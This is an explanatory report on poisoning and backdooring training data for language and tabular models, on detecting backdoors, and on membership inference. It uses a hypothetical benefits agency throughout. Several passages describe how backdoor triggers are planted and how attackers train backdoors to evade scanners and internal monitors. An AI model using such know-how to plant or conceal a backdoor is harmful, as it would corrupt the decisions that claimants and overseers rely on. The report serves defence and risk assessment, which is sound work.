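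Both teams also put the poison directly into the training set. An outside attacker has to get it past the filters that developers use to remove low-quality and repeated text, and would probably have to publish many more documents than end up in the training set. Hu and colleagues cite later work by Graf and colleagues (2026), which found that planted content can get through realistic web-crawl pipelines.

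### When clean data dilutes the poison

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, September 2026) gives some idea of when a single poisoned record matters and when clean data outweighs it. The paper studies how much worse poisoning makes a model on clean data, not whether a backdoor works. Its simplified model has P features to learn and D examples, each carrying information about only one feature. A share ε of the examples is poisoned, and τ is the training procedure's limit on how far any one example can pull the result.

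Suppose first that data are scarce, with only a few examples per feature. Most features receive no poisoned examples. A feature that does receive one has too few clean examples to outweigh it, so its estimate is wrong by about τ. The average squared error is then proportional to ετ².

When data are ample, every feature has many clean examples and a small fraction ε of poisoned ones. The poison shifts each estimate by only about ετ, so the squared error is proportional to (ετ)². Because ε is small, squaring it makes the damage much smaller.

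A lower limit τ reduces the poison's influence but also throws away information from rare, extreme clean examples. Halder and colleagues calculated the damage that remains when τ strikes the best balance. It depends on q, a number that is larger when extreme examples are rarer:

scarce data: damage ∝ ε^(q/(q+2))

ample data: damage ∝ ε^(2−2/q)

For q = 2, the exponent is 1 when data are ample and 1/2 when they are scarce. Reducing the poisoned share by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the damage by a factor of 100 with ample data, but only by a factor of 10 with scarce data.

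At the benefits agency, one false label among thousands of ordinary claims makes almost no difference, but one among five claims from people in some unusual situation could change how the model treats everyone in that situation, however many ordinary claims the agency adds. A backdoor trigger is an extreme case, because hardly any clean record contains it. That may be why adding clean documents did so little to weaken the backdoors in Souly's study, although the theory does not cover backdoors and the paper presenting it did not test this explanation.

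The theory makes strong assumptions, since it describes a kind of linear regression in which extreme examples are fairly common and the poison is as strong as the limit allows. Halder and colleagues argue that language model training has a similar structure, but they present this as a hypothesis.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it moves an input away from normal, as the poisoned share π falls. The necessary strength grows in proportion to π^(−1/2) in a linear model and π^(−1/4) in a model that learns its own features. If the poisoned share falls to a hundredth of its original value, the trigger must become 10 times stronger in the linear model but only about 3.2 times stronger in the feature-learning model. A linear model responds only to the average shift in the poisoned examples, whereas a feature-learning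 model can learn to detect the trigger itself.

Under this result, dilution still weakens an attack, but less than a linear analysis would suggest. The share of poisoned data fell 22-fold between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models. By the second formula, the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times stronger to make up for that drop, but they used the same trigger throughout. The formula comes from a single artificial neuron separating two idealised groups of data, with its detector already pointed at the trigger, so it may not carry over to large language models.

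Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small model to recognise handwritten digits. Their poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a visible mark and the false label 7. When the researchers put the same mark on other digits, the model classified them as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 unmarked images of 0 to 4 with correct labels, the rate rose to 60.5%. The model could no longer attribute the false label to the digits themselves, because only the mark distinguished the poisoned images from the clean ones.

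The same thing happened when the researchers fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, but adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind produced a backdoor that worked 72% of the time. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. An agency that tests a suspicious batch of data by training on that batch alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

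### An agency's own models

Suppose the benefits agency fine-tunes its staff assistant on a few thousand example answers written by employees. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that an insider might need only a few dozen poisoned answers to create a simple backdoor, and that collecting more clean answers would be a poor defence. The assistant could also inherit a backdoor from the supplier. The agency shouldn't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove it, since Hu's backdoors survived training on far more clean examples than most agencies could write.

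The fraud model is different because it learns from tables and the agency retrains it. If the agency trains each new version from scratch on all its past decisions, a poisoned record goes into every version until somebody finds it or the agency stops using records of that age.

Some types of model for tabular data are very easy to poison. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one poisoned row changed a random forest's answer for a chosen case at least 94% of the time on datasets covering banknotes, Californian housing, climate models and other subjects. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Whenever a single row failed, the data contained an exact duplicate of the chosen case with the correct label.

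Results for CatBoost, another program that combines decision trees, varied more. On the Californian data, attacks succeeded 23% of the time with one poisoned row and 93% with three. The predictions of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to produce a probability, hardly changed on most datasets, even with five poisoned rows. Like the one-number fraud model, it has little capacity to make an exception for a single case.

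Backdoors also work on models trained on tables. *CatBack* (2025) reports attack success rates of about 99% on one dataset against XGBoost, a widely used tree-based program, after poisoning 1% of the rows. The model's accuracy on clean rows stayed at about 85%. The experiment shows that 1% was enough, but not whether a smaller share would work or how the number of poisoned rows needed changes as a dataset grows. If an attack did need 1%, the attacker would have to corrupt 1,000 of 100,000 investigated claims, which would be hard to do through caseworkers.

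Some newer models read an organisation's labelled rows as examples each time they make a prediction, instead of training on them, so a poisoned row takes effect immediately. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested two such models on network-traffic data. Ten poisoned rows among 2,000 gave backdoor success rates of 96% and 99.7%. Flipping labels did much less damage. With 20% of them flipped, one model was still 99% accurate and the other 88%.

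How few false records an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the type of model, which DWP keeps secret for its advances model.

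## Can poisoned data or a poisoned model be found before use?

The benefits agency can inspect the claims used to train its fraud model, but not the text used to train its assistant. It can at least protect the records it already holds from tampering.

### Proving that data has not changed

A cryptographic hash, like those that publishers added to their lists of pictures, is a fingerprint of a file, usually 64 characters long regardless of the file's size. Changing one label in a file of a million claims produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The agency computes the hash when a batch of claims arrives and again just before training, and if the two hashes match, the file is the same.

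A hash check fails if an intruder can edit both the file and the stored hash, so organisations add digital signatures. The official who accepts the batch holds a private key, which a program combines with the hash to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can make one. The NSA and its partners want organisations to sign the original data and anyone who later revises it to sign the revision.

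An intruder could still delete a signed batch or put back an old one. The remedy is an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not change old ones. Each entry typically holds the hash of the data, a note of what changed, a signature, and the previous entry's hash. Editing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To hide the edit, the intruder would have to rewrite every later entry, and an auditor who had kept a copy of the latest hash would still notice. Under the NSA guidance, if a database fails this kind of check before a training run, the agency should abort the training and audit the whole database.

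The guidance also calls for signatures that would resist attack by quantum computers, and NIST has published standards for these.

These tools prove who signed the data and that it has not changed since, but not that it was clean when signed. If a dishonest caseworker signs 25 false labels with their own key, every check succeeds. Once someone suspects the caseworker, the agency can use the log to find every label that person set.

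### Filtering the training data

To catch poison that was there from the start, the agency has to judge the content of the records. The NSA and its partners recommend anomaly detection, which removes records that are statistically unlike the rest before training. In the simplified fraud model, an accomplice needed 15 claims with the value 100 and a false "honest" label to get a fraudulent claim of 55 through. Suppose the agency now discards every claim labelled honest that scores above 60. The accomplice can use 34 claims of exactly 60 instead:

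honest average = (100 × 20 + 34 × 60) / 134 ≈ 30.1

threshold = (30.1 + 80) / 2 ≈ 55.1

The filter more than doubles the work but does not stop the attack. A stricter filter would remove honest claims that look irregular, which the model needs in order to learn not to flag people wrongly.

More elaborate filters look inside a model. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists one by Tran and colleagues (2018), which searches for unusual directions in a neural network's internal representations. These are the long lists of numbers that the network computes from each record on the way to an answer. The developer first trains a model on the suspect data. For each label, a program takes the representations of all the records with that label, subtracts their average, and finds the direction in which they vary most. The developer then removes the records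 furthest out along that direction and trains the model again. The method works because backdoored records share a signal the model has learned to use, so their representations tend to cluster away from the others.

The clump has to be big enough to affect the variation. If a share ε of the records sits d standard deviations from the rest in some direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about

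1 + ε(1 − ε)d²

With d = 10, poisoning 1% of the records roughly doubles the variance, while poisoning 0.01% raises it by only 1%, which ordinary differences between records would easily hide. An attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned records is therefore harder to filter out of a larger dataset.

Clean-label poison is also hard to find, because its labels are correct and a check for wrong labels misses it. Poisoned text can look ordinary too. Some earlier attacks on language models used documents laid out as conversations with a chatbot, which a filter could search for. Hu and colleagues wrote their more successful poison as plain prose. In most of their tests it survived later training better than the conspicuous kind, so an attacker doesn't have to weaken the attack to hide it.

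For web data, the NSA guidance suggests checking that sources agree, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. The agency's claims have only one source each, but it could have a second caseworker decide a random sample again without seeing the first decision. If it did this for 5% of the claims labelled honest, and the second caseworker was always right, it would catch at least one of 15 false labels 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵), and at least one of 25 about 72% of the time. Finding one could be enough, since the agency could then use the log to find the rest.

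### Letting many models vote

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned data without finding it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote. A hash of each record determines which part it goes into, so adding records never changes where the others go.

Suppose the agency trains 101 fraud models this way, and on a particular claim 70 vote to flag it and 31 to pass it. Each record that an attacker adds goes into one part and can change at most one vote, even if it completely corrupts the model trained on that part. After 19 poisoned records, the vote is at worst 51 to 50, and the agency still flags the claim. With 20, it can be 50 to 51, and the claim passes. The guarantee is half the margin, rounded down:

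(70 − 31) / 2 = 19.5, so 19 records

This guarantee covers every kind of poison, including clean-label records and backdoors, even if the poison is already in the data. If no more than 19 records are poisoned, the models would have reached the same result without them, although that result may be wrong for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

An altered record counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may go into another. The 70-to-31 vote is therefore safe against only nine altered records. Levine and Feizi avoid the double count for false labels by ignoring the label when they assign records to parts. The caseworker's 25 false labels could still overturn this vote, but not a unanimous one, which is safe against 50.

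Splitting the data among many models lowers accuracy, because each model learns from very little of it. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 models on about 50 images each. The models' vote was right 95.9% of the time, and for half of the test images, adding or removing up to 448 training images provably could not change the result. Accuracy falls much more on harder tasks. On 50,000 small photographs of objects, 50 models were 70.2% accurate, with a median guarantee of nine images. Using 250 models lowered the accuracy to 55.7% and the guarantee to five images, because the weaker models agreed less often.

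Accuracy recovers if an attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled photographs. With 250 models, accuracy reached 90.3%, and the median prediction was guaranteed not to change with up to 124 false labels. The agency could not safely do this with its claims because strangers write them.

The method has improved only modestly since. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) trained the models on overlapping parts of the training data, which raised the share of answers with a guarantee without reducing accuracy. The largest gains ranged from 3.05% to 4.77%, depending on the dataset.

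Training many models does not have to take longer than training one. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) showed this by making each model smaller as they split the data into more parts. On 1.28 million small photographs, training 16 models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large model. However, the 16 models took between 78 and 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, while the single model took about 14 seconds.

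A fraud model that gives a yes-or-no flag suits this method fairly well, and the extra seconds would hardly matter to a caseworker. People in unusual situations are likely to be worse off. If the agency has 100,000 investigated claims, each of the 101 models is trained on about 990, and most may have no claims from a small group in their training data.

The method is harder to apply to language models because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step and each choice affects the next. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of a billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request. They trained each copy on 100 of 50,000 examples. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to force a particular wrong choice. Together,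 the copies chose correctly 67% of the time, up from 40% for the model before fine-tuning. One answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3, though the copies could run in parallel on many processors.

For free text, the guarantees cover only a few tokens. With 20 models, the best method guaranteed that about the first eight tokens of an answer would stay the same if one example was poisoned, and about the first token if nine were.

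Voting can still help where the guarantee does not apply. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a set of human preferences between answers, far more than a vote among 20 models can provably withstand, and voting cut the success rate of the strongest attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. But all the copies start from the same base model. If a supplier's model already has a backdoor, all 500 of the agency's copies would start with it, and voting would offer little protection.

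### Examining a finished model

The agency cannot filter or partition data it never receives, so it has to test the finished model behind its assistant. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for three signs. First, a backdoored model tends to reproduce pieces of its poisoned training data when given only the formatting markers of a conversation. Second, when a trigger is present, the model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the input, and its output becomes less varied. Third, incomplete or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner does not need the exact wording. The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by these signs.

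*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's backdoor scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code, whose harmful output varies. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

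It may also work poorly when the model rarely reproduces the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

For *ToxScreen*, the largest public test of trigger recovery, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models in July 2026, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assume the defender has the model's parameters and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model for comparison. In their simplest test, they inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked each token by how often it produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger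 ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

A real defender would do worse, because Hughes and colleagues had included the trigger in their list of candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. Testing every one-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 is feasible, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. The usual alternative is to guide the search with the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. The team tried three versions of this, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

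Jailbreaks also cause false alarms. In one model with 4 billion parameters, 97% of random tokens made a safety classifier give the wrong answer, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false hits by also measuring how much each candidate weakens the link between the model's parameters and its normal refusals. They also suggest treating any model this easy to jailbreak as suspicious. Token search and this filter are of little use against one of their attacks, which has no trigger word and instead makes the model negative whenever the conversation concerns a certain person.

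Another approach examines the suspect model's parameters without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's parameters from those of the fine-tuned model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Ordinary fine-tuning makes similar changes each time, and token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in at least five clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. An early version of the method raised false alarms on two of six clean models, and a corrected version raised none.

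These results are for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and detection from parameters alone may not work as well on larger ones. Khilar cites a different detector that separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

#### When the attacker knows the test

Khilar also tested attackers who know the method. One added the detector's score to the training loss as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while the score stayed low. The method then found the trigger in none of eight models. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on clean inputs did not change.

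Evading a detector sometimes leaves a backdoor with other weaknesses. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a detector that reconstructs triggers, tested on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The attacker chose positive words as triggers because the detector avoids words naturally linked to the target label. With one such trigger, one version of the detector caught eight of ten models and another caught all ten. With a second trigger, neither version caught any. But the second backdoor also responded to many other positive words, and a simple filter on the model's inputs removed the trigger with a 4% loss of accuracy.

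Hughes and colleagues also had mixed success when they acted as attackers, training backdoored models to behave internally like a clean model on every input that lacked the trigger. Backdoors that made answers negative mostly still worked after this training, but those that switched off refusals worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without it. One larger model lost about half of its general ability.

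Detectors that monitor a model's internal representations while it runs have the same problem. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found that such detectors recognised triggered inputs well when the backdoor was simple but did worse on a model trained to hide its backdoor. Detection is much easier when the trigger is known in advance. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they had planted the triggers themselves. Some of the internal features that revealed a trigger did not control the resulting behaviour, so deleting them would not have removed the backdoor.

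Detection also has mathematical limits. Khilar reviews proofs that someone who constructs a model's parameters directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, at least in certain types of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions. These proofs apply more to a malicious supplier than to an outsider who can only plant documents. Ordinary training must be able to learn an outsider's backdoor, and one theorist Khilar cites argues that this also makes the backdoor possible to reconstruct.

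### Outnumbering the poison

If only a few examples are poisoned, the NSA and its partners also advise adding clean training data, including slightly varied copies of existing records, to "outnumber" the poison until the model "forgets" it.

Adding clean data works in the simplified fraud model. With 1,000 genuine honest claims instead of 100, the accomplice's 15 false records raise the threshold only to 50.6, and the accomplice would need 143 false records to get the claim of 55 through. Clean data should help in the same way against scattered errors, and the guidance gives this advice in a passage on inaccurate information.

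The evidence contradicts the advice to dilute poison with more data when the attack is a backdoor. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, adding far more clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed. The advice fails even when poison is scarce, since 250 documents among roughly 155 million were enough. More honest claims bring an inflated average back down, but more documents without the trigger do not train a model to stop responding to it. In the experiment with handwritten digits, additional clean data strengthened the backdoor. Adding varied copies of existing records carries a further risk, because an agency that copies every record also copies the poison in the same proportion.

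Specialised training may work better than simply more training. One such method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal representations while training it to behave well. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method made backdoors easier to remove when the trigger was unknown. This result also comes from particular test models.

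### Assurances from suppliers

For the assistant, the agency depends heavily on its supplier. The NSA guidance says that developers of general-purpose models should certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, and that buyers should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier that had collected 250 poisoned documents without noticing could sign it in good faith.

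Evidence about filtering would be more useful. The guidance describes filtering at web scale as a "best-effort endeavor" for which nobody can yet prescribe exact methods, but it calls on suppliers to describe their methods and, ideally, provide test results. One informative result would be the share of deliberately planted documents that the filters caught.

An agency that rents its assistant through an online interface cannot use Microsoft's scanner, which needs the parameter file, or Khilar's method, which also needs the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions. It could try the token search from ToxScreen, but testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each would take 3.6 million queries. A more practical option would be a contract that requires the supplier, or an outside evaluator with access to the parameters, to run the scans before delivery and after every update.

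## Can someone tell whether a person's record was used in training?

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a model was trained on a given record, but doesn't change what the model learns, as a poisoner does. The attacker already has the record, or enough of it to enter into the model, so they learn only whether it was in the training data.

The harm from revealing that a person's record was used in training depends on whose records the developer used. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model that sets the dose of a medicine for patients with one disease. Anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient has the disease. Similarly, finding someone's record in the training data for a model built from a register of benefit claimants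 shows that they claimed benefits. If the benefits agency trained a fraud model on investigated cases, finding the record there shows that a caseworker investigated them. If a model was trained on a random sample of all taxpayers, knowing that someone's record was included reveals almost nothing about them.

Models also reveal things about people who were never in their training data. If a fraud model gives high scores to claims with a certain mix of entries, anyone who can query it can find that pattern and apply it to a neighbour. Shokri and colleagues don't count such inferences as leakage, because every useful model allows them. They count only what a model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

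### From DNA mixtures to machine learning

The attack began in genetics. Researchers used to assume that nobody could find an individual in pooled data, such as the share of a group carrying each genetic variant. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this was wrong. At each of about 500,000 places where human DNA varies, they compared a person's DNA with a mixture and with a reference population of similar ancestry:

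D = |person − reference| − |person − mixture|

Suppose one variant makes up 30% of the copies in the reference population and 31% in the mixture, and the person carries only that variant (100%). Then D = 0.70 − 0.69 = 0.01. A single difference this small could easily be due to chance. But if the person's DNA is in the mixture, D is positive on average, and this becomes clear over hundreds of thousands of places. The test detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

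Shokri and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a record had been used to train a machine learning model. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using data they controlled, so they knew which records each shadow model had trained on. They then trained another model to distinguish the shadow models' outputs for those records from their outputs for other records. Guessing would have been right half the time. Against models built from 10,000 shopping records by commercial services, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% for Google's and 74% for Amazon's. On hospital discharge records from Texas, it was right more than 70% of the time.

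The attack works because training reduces a model's loss on its training records, so the model tends to be more confident about them than about new ones. The difference is largest when the model overfits, meaning it fits its training records much better than new records of the same kind.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the attack as a guessing game:

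1. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training data. On tails, they pick a new record from the same source.
3. The attacker receives the record, can query the model, and can draw other records from the source.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record was in the training data.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

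The simplest test is to call a record a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is low. This fails because some records are easy to predict. The fraud model may score a very ordinary claim correctly and confidently even if it never trained on that claim.

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this by asking how models treat the same record when they have trained on it and when they have not. It has four steps:

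1. The attacker trains many reference models (another name for shadow models) on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the record and half do not.
2. The attacker gives the record to every reference model and notes p, the confidence each one gives to the right answer. The attacker converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), because these scores roughly follow a bell curve and the raw confidences do not.
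3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. The attacker queries the target model, finds the height of each curve at the score it returns, and divides the first height by the second.

Suppose the scores average 4 with the record and 2 without it, both curves have a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and the target model's score is 4.5. The averages correspond to confidence levels of about 98% and 88%, and the target model's score corresponds to 99%.

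ratio = exp(−(4.5 − 4)² / 2) / exp(−(4.5 − 2)² / 2) = exp(3) ≈ 20

A score of 4.5 is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. If the averages had been 4 and 3.9, the ratio would have been only 1.06, and the attacker would have learned almost nothing from the same score.

Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models in most of their experiments. Each model took about six minutes to train on small photographs, so training all of them one after another would take roughly a day. A version of the attack that needs less computation trains only models without the record, which the attacker can do before choosing a target. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified at most a fifth fewer training records than the full attack.

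An analyst could carry out this attack on the agency's fraud model, and so could a contractor who had kept a copy of old claims. Claimants could not, because they never see their scores.

### How often is the attacker right?

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate (the share of members the attack flags) against the false positive rate (the share of non-members it flags). The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

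Average accuracy can be a poor measure of privacy risk. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that always identifies a known 0.1% of people and guesses about everyone else with an attack that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does serious harm. In their test on a model that classifies photographs, the simple attack based on low loss was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of records it rated most likely to be members. It was good at recognising non-members, which is of little use to an attacker.

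They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the simple attack identified almost no members, while LiRA identified 8.4% of them on one set of photographs and 27.6% on a harder set. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links this measure to the test in European data protection law of whether someone is "reasonably likely" to be able to single a person out.

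Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false accusations if few of the candidates are members. Take an attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and run it on a million people:

| Share who are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |

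The coin flip in the guessing game makes half the candidates members, so published results usually correspond to the top row. Interpreting the likelihood ratio of 20 also requires accounting for the share of candidates who are members. If that share is 1%, the odds of membership are 1 to 99 before the attack and 20 to 99 after it, a probability of about 17%.

The right base rate depends on what the attacker already knows. For someone testing the whole population, it is near the bottom of the table. For a former partner who knows that a claimant's payments stopped for two months last spring, it is much higher, and the same attack could come close to proving that the claimant's record was used in training.

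### Language models

LiRA needs many copies of a model, and training even one large language model is expensive. Researchers therefore tested language models with weaker attacks, which often did no better than guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked very little.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker can tell if a text was used in training. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In the main test, each model was trained in a single pass over its data, with the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers used 128 reference models to attack each model size.

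The attack beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC never exceeded 0.699, the result for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the largest model was 0.553. AUC did not rise or fall steadily with model size when the training data grew along with the model. When the researchers kept the training data fixed, the attack worked better on larger models.

Repetition also increased the leakage. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

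For many training texts, the attack was right about half the time, and changing the order of the training data could reverse its result. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, but so were half of all the texts tested. If only 1% of the texts tested had been in the training data, about 2.4% of those above the same cut-off would have been. The attack could also reveal that a text was used in training without exposing the text itself, since the researchers could not realistically extract any of the 713.

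Leading language models are far larger than these models, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, the experiment suggests that weak earlier attacks were only part of the explanation, and that training once on a huge body of text leaves only a faint trace of most documents.

### The case that the risk is overstated

Several papers from 2026 argue that the standard tests exaggerate the danger. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated LiRA with 256 reference models against models trained with more precautions against overfitting. These included varying the training images at random, switching off random parts of the network during training, and penalising large parameters. They also tried transfer learning, which starts from a model that has already learned from other images. The strongest results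 from the original version of LiRA on one set of photographs were:

| Training method | Accuracy on new images | AUC | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 0.76 | 10.3% |
| More precautions | 94.1% | 0.66 | 2.7% |
| More precautions and transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.57 | 0.5% |

The models trained on photographs became more accurate as they leaked less. For models trained on shopping records, which are more like an agency's tables, the precautions cut the share of training records identified as such from 4.5% to 0.8% and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

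Earlier tests also helped the attacker by using the target's own training records to set the cut-off score. A real attacker has to set the cut-off using reference models, and Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues found that it transferred badly to the target. On the photographs with more precautions, an attacker aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001% got 0.033% on average. When the attacker guessed that a record had been used in training, the guess was right 91% of the time if a tenth of the candidate records had been used, and 67% of the time if 1% had.

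Tests on finished language models have a different problem. Outsiders cannot retrain these models, so they often treat documents from before the end of the training period as members and later documents as non-members. The two groups differ in topic and style, so an attack may separate them without detecting any memorisation. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, compare this to an observational study in medicine, where the treated patients may differ from the others at the outset. They define memorisation as the effect that including a record has on the model. Adding or leaving out records at random and retraining each time measures this effect reliably, as a randomised trial would. They also offer statistical corrections for designs that need less computation. The benefits agency could use one of these designs when it fine-tunes its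 assistant, by leaving out a random set of example answers to serve as the non-members.

Baidoo and Diboo (2026) write in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that a membership inference attack with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when the training data are a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) makes the broadest criticism of these attacks, covering 61 published pairings of an attack with a dataset. If a tenth of the candidates were members, at least 95% of the positive guesses would have been right in only 16 pairings. No attack was both reliable and computationally light against a model that was accurate and not overfitted. The finding about computation is less reassuring for small models,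 because the review classes any attack that trains two or more extra models as computationally heavy. An attacker who can train 256 models on photographs in a day could probably train 256 on benefit claims too.

Jebreel and colleagues also describe a "membership paradox". If the training data cover a whole population, as in a census, everyone already knows who is in them. If the data cover only part of it, a person can say that the matching record belongs to someone else. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) illustrates the second case with an attacker, Alice, who finds that the training data included records matching what she knows about Neil but still cannot be certain that any of them is his.

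This argument is good when the attacker knows only someone's age, postcode and occupation. It is weaker for the agency's fraud model, because the training data include every investigated claim but only a small part of all claims, and which claims were investigated is secret. A former partner who knows the exact rent, earnings and dates on a claim is unlikely to have matched a stranger's claim by mistake. Being able to deny membership also helps less outside a court, because an employer or a violent ex-partner may act on a suspicion. Jebreel and colleagues themselves accept that uncertain inferences can provide leads for further investigation.

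### Unusual people and small datasets

The risk also differs between people, which average results don't show. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker could still detect some training records in models that were not overfitted. These records were often outliers, far from the typical record with the same label. A model can learn to classify an ordinary record from the many others like it, but it may have to memorise an unusual one. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that attacks succeed systematically more often against outliers and minorities. In a public body's data, these may be people with rare illnesses or unusual households, who cannot choose to keep their records out.

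Khalil and colleagues' results also show that accuracy is a poor guide to privacy. On shopping records, a moderate penalty on large parameters lowered the attack's AUC from 0.573 to 0.522 and raised the model's accuracy from 87.5% to 88.4%. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give slightly less certain answers, raised accuracy a little more, to 88.5%, but made the attack more successful, with an AUC of 0.594.

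Small training sets make it easier to tell whether a person's record was used. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that models trained on small groups of hospital patients often memorise a lot of the data. Fine-tuning a language model carries a similar risk because developers usually train it on the same small dataset several times.

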